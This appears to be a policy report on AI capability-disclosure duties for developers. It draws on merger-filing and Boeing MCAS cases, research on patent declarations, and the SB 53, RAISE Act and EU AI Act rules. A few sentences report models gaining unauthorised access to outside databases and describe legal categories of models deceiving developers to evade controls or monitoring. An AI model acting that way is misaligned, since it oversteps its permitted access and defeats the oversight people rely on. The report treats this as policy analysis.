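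Facebook's false answer did not change the decision, because in 2014 officials had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match users and concluded that the merger would still not harm competition. The approval therefore stood, but Facebook still had to pay the fine because companies must answer correctly whether or not their answers affect the decision.

Facebook had misdescribed something it could do but did not yet offer, much as a developer might misdescribe an undisclosed model. Its answer also depended on the word "reliable", which a company can define for itself. The Commission's announcement does not include a figure for how accurately Facebook could have matched accounts in 2014. An AI regulator could limit this discretion by asking for a number, such as a model's success rate on a named task, instead of asking whether the model can do the task reliably.

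### General Electric's unfinished turbine

In January 2017 General Electric (GE) notified the Commission that it planned to buy LM Wind Power, the only independent maker of wind turbine blades. Officials had to judge whether GE would then refuse to sell blades to competing turbine makers. That depended partly on which turbines GE would soon sell. An offshore wind farm takes about five years to go from contract to installation, so manufacturers often bid with turbines they have not finished designing.

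One question on the form was whether GE had products "likely to be brought to market in the short or medium term". GE answered that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. On the same form, it described competitors' plans for turbines of up to 15 megawatts.

GE was in fact developing a 12-megawatt turbine under the name Project Vera. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) sets out how its work on the project compared with what it told officials:

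| Date | What GE told the Commission | What GE was doing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | It had not yet reached even a feasibility study | Continuing the project on an unchanged schedule |
| 12 December 2016 | GE had rejected an initial proposal for the turbine in September | Looking for a first customer |
| 21 and 23 December 2016 | Nothing new | Writing to customers about bids with the new turbine |
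| 11 January 2017 | It had no larger offshore turbine in development | Preparing to release the turbine commercially by the end of March |
| 16 January 2017 | It could analyse a "hypothetical 10-12MW turbine" | Offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine |

On 20 January GE told officials that it had won French government funding for a prototype, but described the sum as a small share of the cost. Later that day a customer wrote unprompted to the Commission, saying that GE had shared its plans and was a credible future supplier. Officials then demanded internal documents and received more than 350. On 1 February they warned GE that they might open a case against it. GE withdrew the form the next day and filed a corrected one on 13 February. The Commission approved the merger in March 2017 and fined GE €52 million in April 2019.

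### What counted as "in development"

GE had some basis for calling the project uncertain, since it had not finished the early design and its managers had yet to make a "go/no-go" decision. But the Commission gave "in development" its normal meaning and looked at what GE's staff were doing. Engineers were making progress every month, the sales team was approaching customers, and GE planned to use the turbine in bids within weeks. The September rejection had not stopped any of this work. GE had to report the turbine unless its managers cancelled it.

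An AI law could treat unfinished models the same way. A developer might deny having a more capable model because its newest one is still in training, or because its executives have not approved a release. If staff are already using the model, or the company is describing it to customers, the regulator would have good grounds to count it. A purely experimental model would be harder to classify, because the GE decision does not settle how early a project becomes reportable.

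### How the Commission judged negligence

The Commission originally accused GE of giving false information "intentionally or at least negligently". By the end it alleged only negligence, as the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* on the GE case records. It gave five reasons for this finding:

1. The questions were standard and clear, and GE had experience of European merger reviews.
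2. GE had described its competitors' future turbines at length, so it understood what the form was asking.
3. Officials had asked about GE's own plans repeatedly.
4. GE should have known that the answer mattered, because officials had told it so and because turbine makers compete through new designs.
5. GE's representative had signed the declaration, which warned of fines.

GE replied that its errors were minor and inadvertent, and that officials could have asked more questions if in doubt. It had told them about an early design and supplied four internal documents. But all four dated from September or earlier, and GE had described the most complete one as out of date. The Commission held that officials should not have to extract information that belonged on the form. It also held that GE's reliance on lawyers was not a reason to reduce the fine.

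GE disclosed part of the project, which makes honest confusion more believable than if it had hidden the project entirely. Still, its sales staff were offering customers a turbine that the company told the regulator it was not developing. Under a negligence standard, a regulator can punish that contradiction without finding out whether the people who filled in the form knew about the sales letters. At a large AI developer, too, the people who write to regulators may not be the ones who run the models. If the law punished only deliberate lies, a developer could protect itself by keeping its policy staff uninformed.

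GE also argued that its answer had made no difference. The Commission accepted that it would have approved the merger anyway, but said its reasoning would have been wrong because it would have underestimated GE as a competitor. It judged the seriousness of the error by how important the information was to the investigation, "regardless of the final outcome". European merger officials therefore don't have to prove that an incorrect answer changed the outcome, which the FTC failed to prove about Rambus's deception.

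The fine was about 0.05% of GE's 2018 revenue of €103 billion, and about a twentieth of the maximum.

In 2021 the Commission fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million under the same rules for failing to disclose a research project while officials were reviewing its takeover by Merck. The project was closely linked to a business that the companies had agreed to sell to win approval, so hiding it affected what the buyer of that business would receive. A regulator that exempts a developer on condition that it gives up or restricts a capability would face a similar risk, because the developer could leave a related project out of the agreement.

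### Boeing and the pilot-training decision

In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of an existing airliner. Its larger engines made the nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners perform in certification but not in normal service. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down.

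At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one group of officials decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and a separate group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. "Level B" training took a few hours on a computer or tablet, while "Level D" required a full flight simulator. Boeing wanted nothing stricter than Level B, because cheaper training would make the aircraft more attractive to airlines.

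According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose account Boeing accepted as true, Boeing told training officials in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn. Boeing later changed the software so that it could activate at almost any speed, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the officials assessing airworthiness about the change, but not those deciding on training. The training group still didn't know about it when they provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

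In November 2016 the project's chief technical pilot saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that nobody had told them about the change. According to the agreement, both men understood that they were responsible for correcting what officials had been told, but they did not. A week later the chief pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, saying that it operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January. The final report, in July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS, so airlines' manuals left it out too.

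A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training officials learned only after this crash that MCAS could activate at low speeds. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people, and US authorities grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

Boeing's description may have been accurate at first. The deception began when employees learned that it was wrong and let officials keep relying on it. The same could happen with an AI model, so a disclosure duty would have to require updates. Boeing had also given the correct information to one part of the FAA, but not to the officials who needed it. Similarly, telling a government testing institute about an AI capability may not inform the officials writing the rule, unless the law specifies who must receive the report or requires agencies to share it.

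### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

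Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. They said that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness officials about the change. Boeing's admissions are strong evidence of what the company accepted, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud charges over the same events.

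In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died, which gave their families rights under a federal law on crime victims. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud; the company agreed to plead guilty that July, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. Fortune (2025) reports that diversity initiatives were among the judge's concerns and that the delay helped Boeing by letting it reopen negotiations.

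Those talks ended without a guilty plea. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its conduct had broken the law. It had to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million, pay the families $444.5 million, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The earlier and further penalties together came to twice the estimated saving on training, which prosecutors thought was the legal maximum.

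O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he saw no legal power to reject the agreement, though he thought it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the families' challenge (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It held that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing has not been convicted over the 737 MAX, although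 prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

### Direct questions and the duty to answer

The European cases were easier to prove than the American one because officials had asked each company a written question, the company had a legal duty to answer it correctly, and carelessness was enough for a fine. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy, which required proof that its employees intended to deceive the FAA. They obtained admissions and far more money, but the case took more than five years and ended without the company going to trial.

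Copying the European approach for AI would require a law that obliges developers to answer the regulator's questions. GE and Facebook had to fill in the Commission's form because they needed its approval to complete their mergers, and Boeing needed the FAA's decision before US airlines could fly its aircraft. An AI developer needs no such approval while a regulator is writing a rule.

A direct question also covers only what the regulator thinks to ask about. The Commission's form covered future products in general terms, so GE could not defend itself by saying that officials had not asked specifically about a 12-megawatt turbine. An AI regulator could similarly combine specific questions with a general one about any other capability that might affect the rule.

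### How the truth came out

None of the three best-documented cases came to light through an inspection.

| Company | What exposed the problem | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Its own plans for new features | About 22 months after the merger form |
| GE | An unsolicited letter from a customer | Nine days after the merger form |
| Boeing | A fatal crash | Nearly two years after the chief pilot's discovery |

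The Commission called the customer's letter in the GE case "coincidental" and thought it would probably not have discovered the error otherwise. Before the letter arrived, officials had asked about GE's plans several times over three months and had requested internal documents, but had not found the error.

Case reports cannot show how many other companies gave false answers that nobody discovered. The Commission may have issued few fines because nearly all companies are honest, or because many deceive it and are seldom caught. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Facebook wanted to launch its features and GE wanted to sell its turbine, so both eventually had to tell outsiders about the technology they had misdescribed. A developer that uses a model only internally may never have to tell outsiders about it.

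## What data on patent declarations show about disclosure rules

The cases above came to light because someone exposed the companies or because they went to court. Most firms that help write standards never end up in such a case, but many file statements about their patents, and standards bodies publish thousands of these statements. Economists have used them to study how firms ordinarily respond to disclosure rules. Firms often list patents that the standard turns out not to need, or say they own relevant patents without naming any.

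### How disclosure policies differ

Under many policies, a firm has to disclose its patents only if it joins a particular working group or submits a technical proposal. According to the National Academies, most policies also cover patents owned by a firm's affiliates, and quite a few encourage or require participants to report relevant patents that they know other companies own. Some standards bodies have no disclosure rule, and their members may instead agree in advance to license any essential patents they own.

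The policies also differ in how hard a firm has to look for relevant patents. Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents*, compared thirteen standards bodies. ETSI, the European telecommunications body, demanded the most, asking members to make "reasonable endeavors" to identify such patents. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Wi-Fi standards, covered only patents that a participant was "personally aware" of. An engineer who didn't know about an employer's patents might therefore have nothing to report to IEEE.

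Most of the thirteen standards bodies encouraged early disclosure, but few set a deadline. Typically, the chair asks about patents at the start of each meeting, and firms file a written declaration later. On average, firms declared a patent in writing five years after applying for it and 1.6 years after a patent office granted it. These averages do not show how many firms were late, because no dataset records when each body chose the technology in its standards, and an engineer may have mentioned the patent at a meeting years before the firm declared it.

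The policies differ most visibly in how much detail they require. A specific disclosure lists patents or patent applications by number. In a blanket disclosure, a firm says it believes it owns relevant patents without identifying them. This saves the firm the work of searching its own patents and leaves that work to everyone else, although the firm is probably best placed to do it.

A blanket disclosure with a licensing promise is enough if the standards body only wants to assure manufacturers that they will be able to get a licence. But engineers who want to avoid a patented design have to know which patent covers it. According to the National Academies, working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, often use disclosures to design around patents. This is much less realistic for a large standard with thousands of declared patents.

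### What thirteen archives contain

Bekkers and colleagues collected 4,910 declarations from 926 organisations. About half were blanket disclosures, but the share varied greatly between standards bodies. The table gives figures for six of the thirteen bodies, including the Open Mobile Alliance (OMA), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA).

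| Standards body | Policy on blanket disclosures | Blanket share of declarations | Average number of patents in other declarations | Share promising free licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Not allowed | 10% | 39.2 | 0% |
| OMA | Not allowed | 0% | 9.2 | 0% |
| IETF | Allowed only with a free licence | 57% | 2.7 | 37% |
| IEEE | Allowed | 46% | 2.6 | 2% |
| ITU | Allowed unless the firm refuses to license | 68% | 1.9 | 6% |
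| TIA | Allowed | 91% | 1.4 | 1% |

Firms mostly gave as much detail as the rules required. At ETSI, 10% of declarations were general promises to license, which ETSI accepts in addition to the required lists. The licensing terms firms offered also followed each organization's policy. ETSI and OMA provided only for FRAND promises, while many IETF working groups preferred technology that anyone could use for free.

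The IETF figures suggest that some firms did not follow its policy, which allowed blanket disclosures only with a free licence. Blanket disclosures without one made up about 20% of all declarations, even if every declaration with a free licence was also a blanket disclosure. Bekkers and colleagues recorded the rules only between 2012 and 2014, so some firms may have filed under an earlier policy. Otherwise, the IETF was accepting declarations that broke its rule.

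The choice of standards body was a much better guide to how specific a declaration would be than the type of firm that filed it. Declarations at ETSI were 46 percentage points less likely to be blanket disclosures than those at ANSI, an American standards organisation. Upstream firms, such as licensing companies, universities and chipmakers, supply technology to others, while downstream firms, such as phone makers and software companies, sell finished products and services. After allowing for the standards body and the year, upstream firms were 6 points more likely than downstream firms to file a blanket disclosure. They were also about 2 points less likely to promise free licences, probably because they depend more on royalties.

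### Why firms choose blanket disclosures

Lerner, Tabakovic and Tirole (2016), in *Patent Disclosures and Standard-Setting*, interviewed nearly a dozen lawyers, executives and other practitioners about how firms decide what to disclose. Searching a large collection of patents can take lawyers thousands of hours. The results may soon be out of date, because both the draft standard and the claims in a patent application keep changing. Some firms also worry that giving a list implies they guarantee it is complete, which could expose them to a competition lawsuit if they accidentally leave a patent out.

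Firms that plan to charge royalties have reasons to list specific patents. They already keep track of which patents cover which parts of a standard, so a list is easier for them to prepare. They believe a list will help them in court and in licence negotiations. It may also commit them to license only the patents on it, while a blanket promise covers every essential patent they own.

Lerner and colleagues built a model of this choice. A firm proposes adding a patented feature to a standard, which would raise the standard's value to users from *V − e* to *V*. The patent is major if it covers the only way to provide the feature and minor if there is an alternative. The standards body can tell which it is only by investigating, which costs money and delays the standard. In the model, a specific disclosure amounts to a claim that the patent is important and can earn a higher royalty, so an owner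 may be tempted to present a minor patent as major.

The model predicts that firms will make blanket disclosures more often when their patents are weaker or when they sell more products that use the standard. Suppose a specific disclosure would bring in $3 million more in royalties but lead to an investigation that delays the standard by a year. A company that only licenses patents may accept the delay, but a phone maker that would lose $5 million in sales because of it would do better with a blanket disclosure.

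To test these predictions, Lerner and colleagues examined 10,258 disclosures that 533 organisations made to seven standards bodies by the end of 2012. Patents that scored higher on common measures of quality were more likely to appear in specific disclosures, and large downstream firms were less likely to make them. Bekkers and colleagues found the opposite pattern for downstream firms. They suggest that the results may differ because the two teams used different samples, firm classifications or treatments of firm size. It is therefore still unclear which firms prefer blanket disclosures.

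### Citations and lawsuits after disclosure

A declaration shows only that the owner thinks a patent may be essential. Bekkers and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of whether declared patents mattered. They matched each of 6,723 declared US patents with an undeclared patent from the same field and year that had a similar number of claims. Later patents cited the declared patents 68 times on average and the others 39 times. Owners or their opponents had gone to court over 7.2% of the declared patents and 1.8% of the others.

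Firms may simply declare patents that were already important. To separate this from any change after disclosure, the researchers estimated a version of this equation:

*citations in a year = α × declared + β × after disclosure + γ + error*

Here, *declared* is 1 for a patent that its owner declares at some point and 0 for a comparison patent. *After disclosure* is 1 once a patent's owner has declared it and 0 otherwise. The term *γ* is the average for patents of the same age in the same year. So *α* measures how much more often other patents cited declared patents from the start, and *β* measures the change after disclosure.

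Before disclosure, declared patents received 1.3 more citations a year than the original comparison patents, and the gap did not widen afterward. The researchers then chose new comparison patents that had received as many citations as the declared ones before disclosure. Relative to these, declared patents received 0.34 more citations a year after disclosure, an increase of about 12%. The estimate fell to 0.17 when the researchers also allowed for fixed differences between individual patents.

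ETSI accounts for much of that small figure. Without its patents, the increase was 0.65 citations a year. At ETSI, citations fell by 0.25 a year after disclosure. Bekkers and colleagues think that because ETSI requires lists, firms name patents they are unsure about, and interest in these patents fades when the final standard does not use them. A later study they cite, by Brachtendorf, Gaessler and Harhoff, supports this explanation. It compared the wording of ETSI patents with that of the standards and found that citations rose after disclosure for patents whose text closely matched the standard and fell for those with less overlap.

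Lawsuits followed a similar pattern. After disclosure, the chance that a patent would face its first lawsuit in a given year rose by 0.23 percentage points. There was no clear rise at ETSI, perhaps because many of its declared patents are not essential, or at the IETF, where many owners let anyone use their patents for free. Across all standards bodies, lawsuits did not increase for patents with a promise of free licences, since there is little reason to sue over them.

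None of this proves that ETSI's rule caused firms to declare weaker patents. ETSI also differs from most of the other bodies because it covers mobile phones, a technology with an active market in licences. The only other body in the sample with a similar rule, OMA, received just 100 declarations. A better test would follow a standards body that switched from blanket disclosures to lists and compare it with similar bodies that did not. Such changes are rare because they often need the support of a large majority of members.

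The archives also leave out patents that firms hid, like the ones Rambus kept from JEDEC, and researchers have no easy way to find the patents behind a blanket disclosure. Bekkers, Baron and colleagues (2014) caution in *Selected quantitative studies of patents in standards*, an earlier report based on much of the same data, that disclosure rules cannot guarantee that lists are complete or that every patent on them is essential. The data are therefore much more useful for studying how firms disclose patents than for estimating how often they hide them.

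### Over-declaration and the lack of checks

Firms over-declare when they list patents that turn out not to be essential. Bekkers and colleagues cite two studies, from 2005 and 2017, suggesting that only 20% to 40% of the patents declared to ETSI are essential. They expect the share to vary between standards bodies and over time. If those percentages applied to an average ETSI declaration of about 39 patents, about 8 to 16 of them would be essential.

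Firms can over-declare in good faith. A patent may match an early draft of a standard but not the final version, or a patent office may narrow the patent's claims. Few standards bodies require firms to update their declarations when this happens. Some firms may also inflate their lists to strengthen their position in royalty negotiations.

The threat of forfeiture encourages long lists too, because there is usually no penalty for listing an irrelevant patent. Suppose a firm has 100 patents, each with a 5% chance of being essential, and an essential patent is worth $2 million in royalties. Leaving any patent off the list would cost the firm an average of $100,000 in forfeited royalties. If listing a patent costs $1,000, the firm should list all 100, even though it expects about 95 to be irrelevant.

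Standards bodies do not check whether declared patents are essential, and only a court can settle the question. In 2017 the European Commission expressed concern that the public knew little about which patents were essential, and a study for the Commission later examined whether public checks were feasible. The Commission proposed an EU register with such checks in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

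Britain considered similar measures in 2025, when the UK Intellectual Property Office asked in its *Consultation on Standard Essential Patents* whether small firms could afford the checks that private companies sell. The office suggested that it could run its own service, the government could accredit an outside provider, or both could leave the matter to the market. It also asked how to make patent owners submit accurate and timely information. In October 2026 the government decided against both mandatory disclosure and a government-run checking service, according to C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong patent rights and welcomed the decision. These decisions suggest that a government may find it hard to add checks to a disclosure system that has long operated without them, though they do not show that checks fail.

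### Vague and excessive reports about AI

If AI developers respond as patent owners have, a duty to disclose capabilities could produce vague reports and excessively long ones, as well as silence. A patent owner can earn royalties by being specific, but a developer that describes a capability precisely may only get a stricter rule, so developers would probably use blanket statements where the law allowed them. Other members of a standards body also informally press firms to list their patents, because the members would otherwise have to search for the patents themselves. An AI developer's competitors have less reason to press for details if a vague report leads to a more lenient rule for them all.

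A blanket disclosure about AI capabilities would also be less useful than one about patents. A patent owner's blanket disclosure usually comes with a promise to license, which protects manufacturers even if they never learn which patents it covers. If a developer says only that "some of our models may have capabilities relevant to this rule", the regulator gets no such protection and still doesn't know where to set a threshold.

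The IETF's policy lets firms be vague only if they give up their royalties. A regulator could adopt a similar compromise by accepting a blanket statement only from a developer that agrees to the strictest obligations in the final rule, and requiring details from any developer that wants lighter ones. The regulator would need to enforce this condition more consistently than the IETF apparently did.

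Heavy penalties for omissions would encourage overlong reports, which can also cause officials to miss an important finding. Suppose officials have time to examine ten findings before they must finalize the rule, and only one of a developer's findings matters. If the developer reports 20 findings and officials choose ten at random, they have a 50% chance of examining the important one. If it reports 100, the chance falls to 10%, even though the developer has left nothing out.

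## What AI laws already require developers to reveal

Governments in the United States and Europe already require frontier developers to report some information about their models, mostly about accidents, the risk of catastrophe or models that are about to go on sale. None of the requirements described below makes a developer tell officials what its undisclosed models can do on the grounds that those officials are writing or revising a rule, although New York's law comes fairly close.

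| Law or policy | Who reports to whom | What they report, and when | Models used only internally | Link to writing or revising rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million, to the Office of Emergency Services and the public | Risk assessments at release; risks from internal use every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Partly covered | Yearly review of definitions, with voluntary public comments |
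| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Mainly the same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services and the public | As in California, but serious incidents within 72 hours | Partly covered | The office that receives the reports also writes rules |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A report on each model before release; serious incidents within days | Less detail than for released models | Review of the Code at least every two years |
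| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer, to federal agencies | Access to a model for up to 30 days before selected partners get it | Only if the developer offers | Officials set a threshold using classified tests |
| White House demand, October 2026 | All AI companies, to a White House task force | Incidents, immediately | Apparently covered | None announced |

### Reports under California's SB 53

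California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer would therefore not have to publish this report for an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

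Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the developer informs the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The list does not include the ability to speed up AI research, though that ability might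 affect the risk that a model evades control.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in February, and a test in March shows that the model can break into half of the company networks it attacks. If the developer assesses the catastrophic risk of this use, it has to send the state a summary. The summary could truthfully conclude that the risk is low because only trusted staff have access. As Kwon and Casper point out, the developer does not have to supply the test data, so officials might never see the 50% figure.

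Discovering a dangerous capability is not a "critical safety incident" either. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

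SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to particular audiences, so it should cover what a developer tells officials who are writing a rule. The state does not have to prove harm to competition, as the FTC would have had to in the Unocal case. But the ban does not cover a developer that says nothing, and one that understated its model's hacking success rate could argue that its statement was about a capability rather than catastrophic risk.

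### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the Legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

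These definitions determine who has to report, and hidden capabilities could affect whether the definitions are sensible. If a developer learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the current threshold would not cover that model, and the developer would know this before anyone else.

The California Department of Technology has not collected evidence in a way that would reveal an undisclosed model. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited anyone to comment on the definitions before 1 June 2026, but commenting was voluntary. The department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish every response with the sender's name, so a developer could hardly use the form to describe such a model.

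The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential information about internal models, but the Department of Technology might not be able to see it. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employees' warnings to other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use of models. Another clause limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The department might argue that its review creates such a need. If it doesn't get access, it has to recommend definitions without the state's best information about the models they are meant to cover.

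The law also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple and can be verified by outsiders. Revenue fits these criteria well, and computing power fits them to some extent. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit them less well, because outsiders would need access to the model and have to agree on how to test it.

Even a well-informed recommendation from the department cannot by itself change which developers the law covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make that change by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this power with the department's yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that wanted to keep a lenient definition would therefore have a second chance to influence the outcome when the Legislature considered amending the law.

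### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues published in November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

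SB 53 is therefore less closely tied to rulemaking than a capability disclosure duty would be. Its reports are meant to inform future rules in general, but considering a particular rule does not trigger a duty to report.

In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider several basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

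The Carnegie study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and it is too early to measure how well developers have complied. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until January 2027. SB 53 requires no public report on the summaries of internal use, even an anonymised one, so outsiders may not learn whether those summaries contain anything useful. Several contributors to the study also have a professional interest in the subject. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

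### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's law, including its definitions, its ban on misleading statements and its requirement that developers summarize risks from internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

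The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law on incident reports and summaries of internal use. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If a developer wants to send its summaries of internal use less often than every three months, New York officials must approve the schedule, whereas in California the developer only has to notify officials.

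Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. This helps regulators know which companies to ask. But the statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and does not have to list its models. The law also applies only to models built, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that staff train and use entirely in California.

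The main difference for rulemaking is that New York gives one office both the information and the power to act on it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries of internal use and may share them with other government bodies. It can also issue regulations, including new reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. From January 2028 it must report every year on developments in the field and any changes it recommends to the law. An official drafting a regulation in New York could therefore consult recent information about models the public doesn't know about.

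That information may still be too limited. The summaries concern catastrophic risk and need not include test results, and a developer does not have to send an extra one when the office starts work on a regulation. The office could perhaps use its power over reporting to fill this gap without a new statute, though it has not yet had a chance to try.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes both state laws as requiring developers to disclose what frontier models can do. This somewhat overstates the requirement, since the laws call for summaries of risk assessments, and officials may not be able to infer capabilities from them. The article is right that neither law lets regulators stop a developer from deploying a model.

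### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. It requires extra safety measures for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* emphasises that signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

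The Code's most detailed disclosure is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the report includes a description of the model and its systemic risks, the measures taken against those risks, and the developer's reasons for deploying it. This is much closer to a description of capabilities than anything in the American state laws, but the developer only has to send it before placing the model on the market.

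Kwon and Casper explain that the main document for a model that stays inside the company is a general safety framework. They think the Act probably covers many internal models, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". It exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, but a research model that also wrote code for the company's products would probably not qualify. The Commission would still receive less detail about such a model than about one on sale.

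Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They have two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission does not have to wait for these reports. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could use these powers to ask a developer directly about an internal model. The state laws in California and New York do not clearly give any official that power. But the Commission's powers are meant for enforcing existing rules, so a developer might object if officials used them to collect evidence for a new one.

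The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may update it to reflect new technology or risks. The Code dates from July 2025, so the first review should come by mid-2027. Developers can influence the result, because the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version and they can withdraw whenever they like. Hiding a capability during the review might lead to a weaker Code, and a developer that disclosed one could still leave if it disliked the stricter text that followed.

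Signatories already discuss the Code with officials. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting about how companies were carrying out the Code's safety measures. Such meetings resemble the informal conversations that Coglianese and colleagues recommend and have the same weakness, because companies choose what to mention.

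### Undefined terms and changing models

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that these laws left important terms undefined. Both state laws require a developer to explain in its safety framework how it reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so one developer might apply the word to any model that 50 engineers use every day, and another only to a model that the whole company relies on.

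The final version of New York's law, which the governor signed two months later, still uses the word without defining it. The state's new office could define it by regulation. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of models and developers, so it does not have to address the problem.

Kwon and Casper also criticised the laws for relying on assessments made at a single moment. Developers usually update a model on sale in distinct versions, because customers want it to be stable. Inside a company, staff can keep training a model, connect it to new tools or let it direct other AI systems, and all of these changes can happen between reports.

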